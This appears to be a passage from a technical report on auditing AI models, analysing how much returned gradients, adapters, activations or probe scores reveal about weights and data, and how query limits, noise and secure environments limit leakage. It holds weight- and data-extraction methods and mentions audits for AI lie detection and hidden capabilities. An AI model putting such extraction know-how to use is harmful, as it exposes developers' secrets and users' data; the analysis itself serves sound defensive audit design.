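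An adapter that a developer returns after very short training is a compressed gradient. B normally starts at zero and A at random values A₀. After one plain gradient step of size η,

B = −ηGA₀ᵀ

For a single token, every column of B is a multiple of δ, and the multiples depend on r random projections of x. An auditor who can repeat the step with different known starting matrices can reconstruct G completely from 512 adapters of rank 16, which together provide 8,192 projections.

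Sami and colleagues study adapters in federated learning, where a dishonest server tries to recover the users' data. They note that the earlier span attack works on adapters only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. Their attack avoids this limit by preparing the pretrained model so that each column of B reveals the token at a different position and different blocks reveal different groups of tokens.

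An auditor cannot prepare the developer's model, but can choose a text with fewer tokens than the adapter's rank. A developer could therefore require a minimum amount of training data and a minimum number of steps, and keep the starting matrix fixed and secret. The simplest protection is to keep the adapter on the server and let the auditor query the fine-tuned model. The auditor could then test whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability, but could not study what changed inside the model.

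### Counting numbers against weights

The amount returned varies enormously between these options. The table gives the number of values for one 8,192-square matrix and a 1,000-token text.

| What the developer returns | Numbers | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 67.1 million | The spans of the inputs and errors |
| Separate factors | 16.4 million | Every input and error |
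| Activations | 8.2 million | Every input |
| Rank-16 adapter | 262,144 | Mixtures of inputs and errors |
| Random projection | 10,000 | Approximate inner products |
| One probe's scores | 1,000 | One component of each input |
| Norm | 1 | The gradient's overall size |

The matrix has 67.1 million unknown weights. Nobody can determine all of them from fewer independent numbers without already knowing something about the weights or relying on limited precision. Bits are therefore a better unit than numbers. If a developer stores each weight of a 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, there are only 35 GB of weights to keep secret, even if the interface returns 16-bit values.

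A limit on the total data returned for the whole model would not be enough to protect each matrix. One 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes up 134 MB at 16 bits, so a limit of 1 GB, less than 1% of the model, could cover several complete matrices if the auditor used it all on a few layers. The developer would need to track how much it has returned for each matrix across all auditors, because they could pool their equations.

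The count should also include only secret information. If the model was lightly fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker may need to find only the small difference between its weights and the public ones. Someone who wants to imitate the model's behaviour may not need the weights at all. Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary querying as a medium risk for model theft because a competitor can train a copy on the outputs.

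### Query limits and noise

A query limit protects a matrix only if the limit is well below the number of independent inputs needed to solve for the matrix. Exact inputs and outputs for 1,000 tokens leave about 88% of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix undetermined. But 1,000 tokens is only about two pages of text, too little for most audits.

Goyal and colleagues' results give some idea of how a tighter query limit would affect audits. Cutting the lie detector's transcripts from 3,000 to 100 lowered its AUROC by about 0.06 with access to a hidden layer and by about 0.17 without it. For detecting manipulated responses, queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference. A developer who wants to allow fewer queries can therefore offset the loss for some auditors by giving them deeper access, but not for those measuring fairness, for whom access added little.

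Averaging over tokens lets the interface allow more queries before an auditor could solve for W. A linear layer maps the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs, so averages still provide valid equations for W. But each transcript then supplies only one equation per output instead of one per token. With 3,000 transcripts, the auditor has only 3,000 equations for each output's 8,192 weights, even if the replies are long.

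Hurel and colleagues recommend restricting interfaces to a defined evaluation task and reviewing query patterns. A reviewer could notice someone sending thousands of one-token texts or trying many targets on the same prompt. Reviews would be less useful against an auditor with activation access, who could recover weights using ordinary varied text.

Noise makes each response less useful, but an attacker can compensate by collecting more responses. Suppose the inputs to an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix are independent and equally strong, and the developer adds noise to the outputs. To estimate typical weights to within about 10%, an attacker needs roughly 16,000 tokens if the noise is a tenth as large as the outputs, and 830,000 if it is equally large. Three thousand transcripts of 280 tokens each would be enough for the second case. Real inputs are weak in some directions, and the weights along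 those directions would take more tokens to estimate.

The same noise may harm an audit less. If a probe's scores follow bell curves and give an AUROC of 0.98, adding noise as large as the scores' normal spread lowers it to about 0.93. Averaging over 100 tokens with independent noise shrinks the noise by a factor of ten and may recover most of the loss. Noise does more damage when the evidence is in a single token or a very small error, because there is nothing to average.

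Noise works better if the developer reuses the same noise when a request is repeated. Combining it with a query limit also helps, because the limit stops the attacker from averaging over many different texts.

Another compromise is a secure environment, where auditors can examine sensitive information without taking it away. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes running tests this way and reports trials by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on small, non-production systems. An auditor could work with full gradients there and export only scores or summaries. The developer would still have to check the exports, because a file of summary statistics could contain encoded weights.

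A dishonest developer can also invent a small return, such as a norm or a probe score, much more easily than a consistent set of activations across many layers. Goyal and colleagues found no sign of swapped responses when they looked at outputs alone. As a possible safeguard, the developer could commit cryptographically to the full activations before the auditor picks a few at random to inspect. Inspecting one token at one layer of this width reveals 8,192 numbers, so the auditor could make occasional checks without collecting enough to solve for the matrix.
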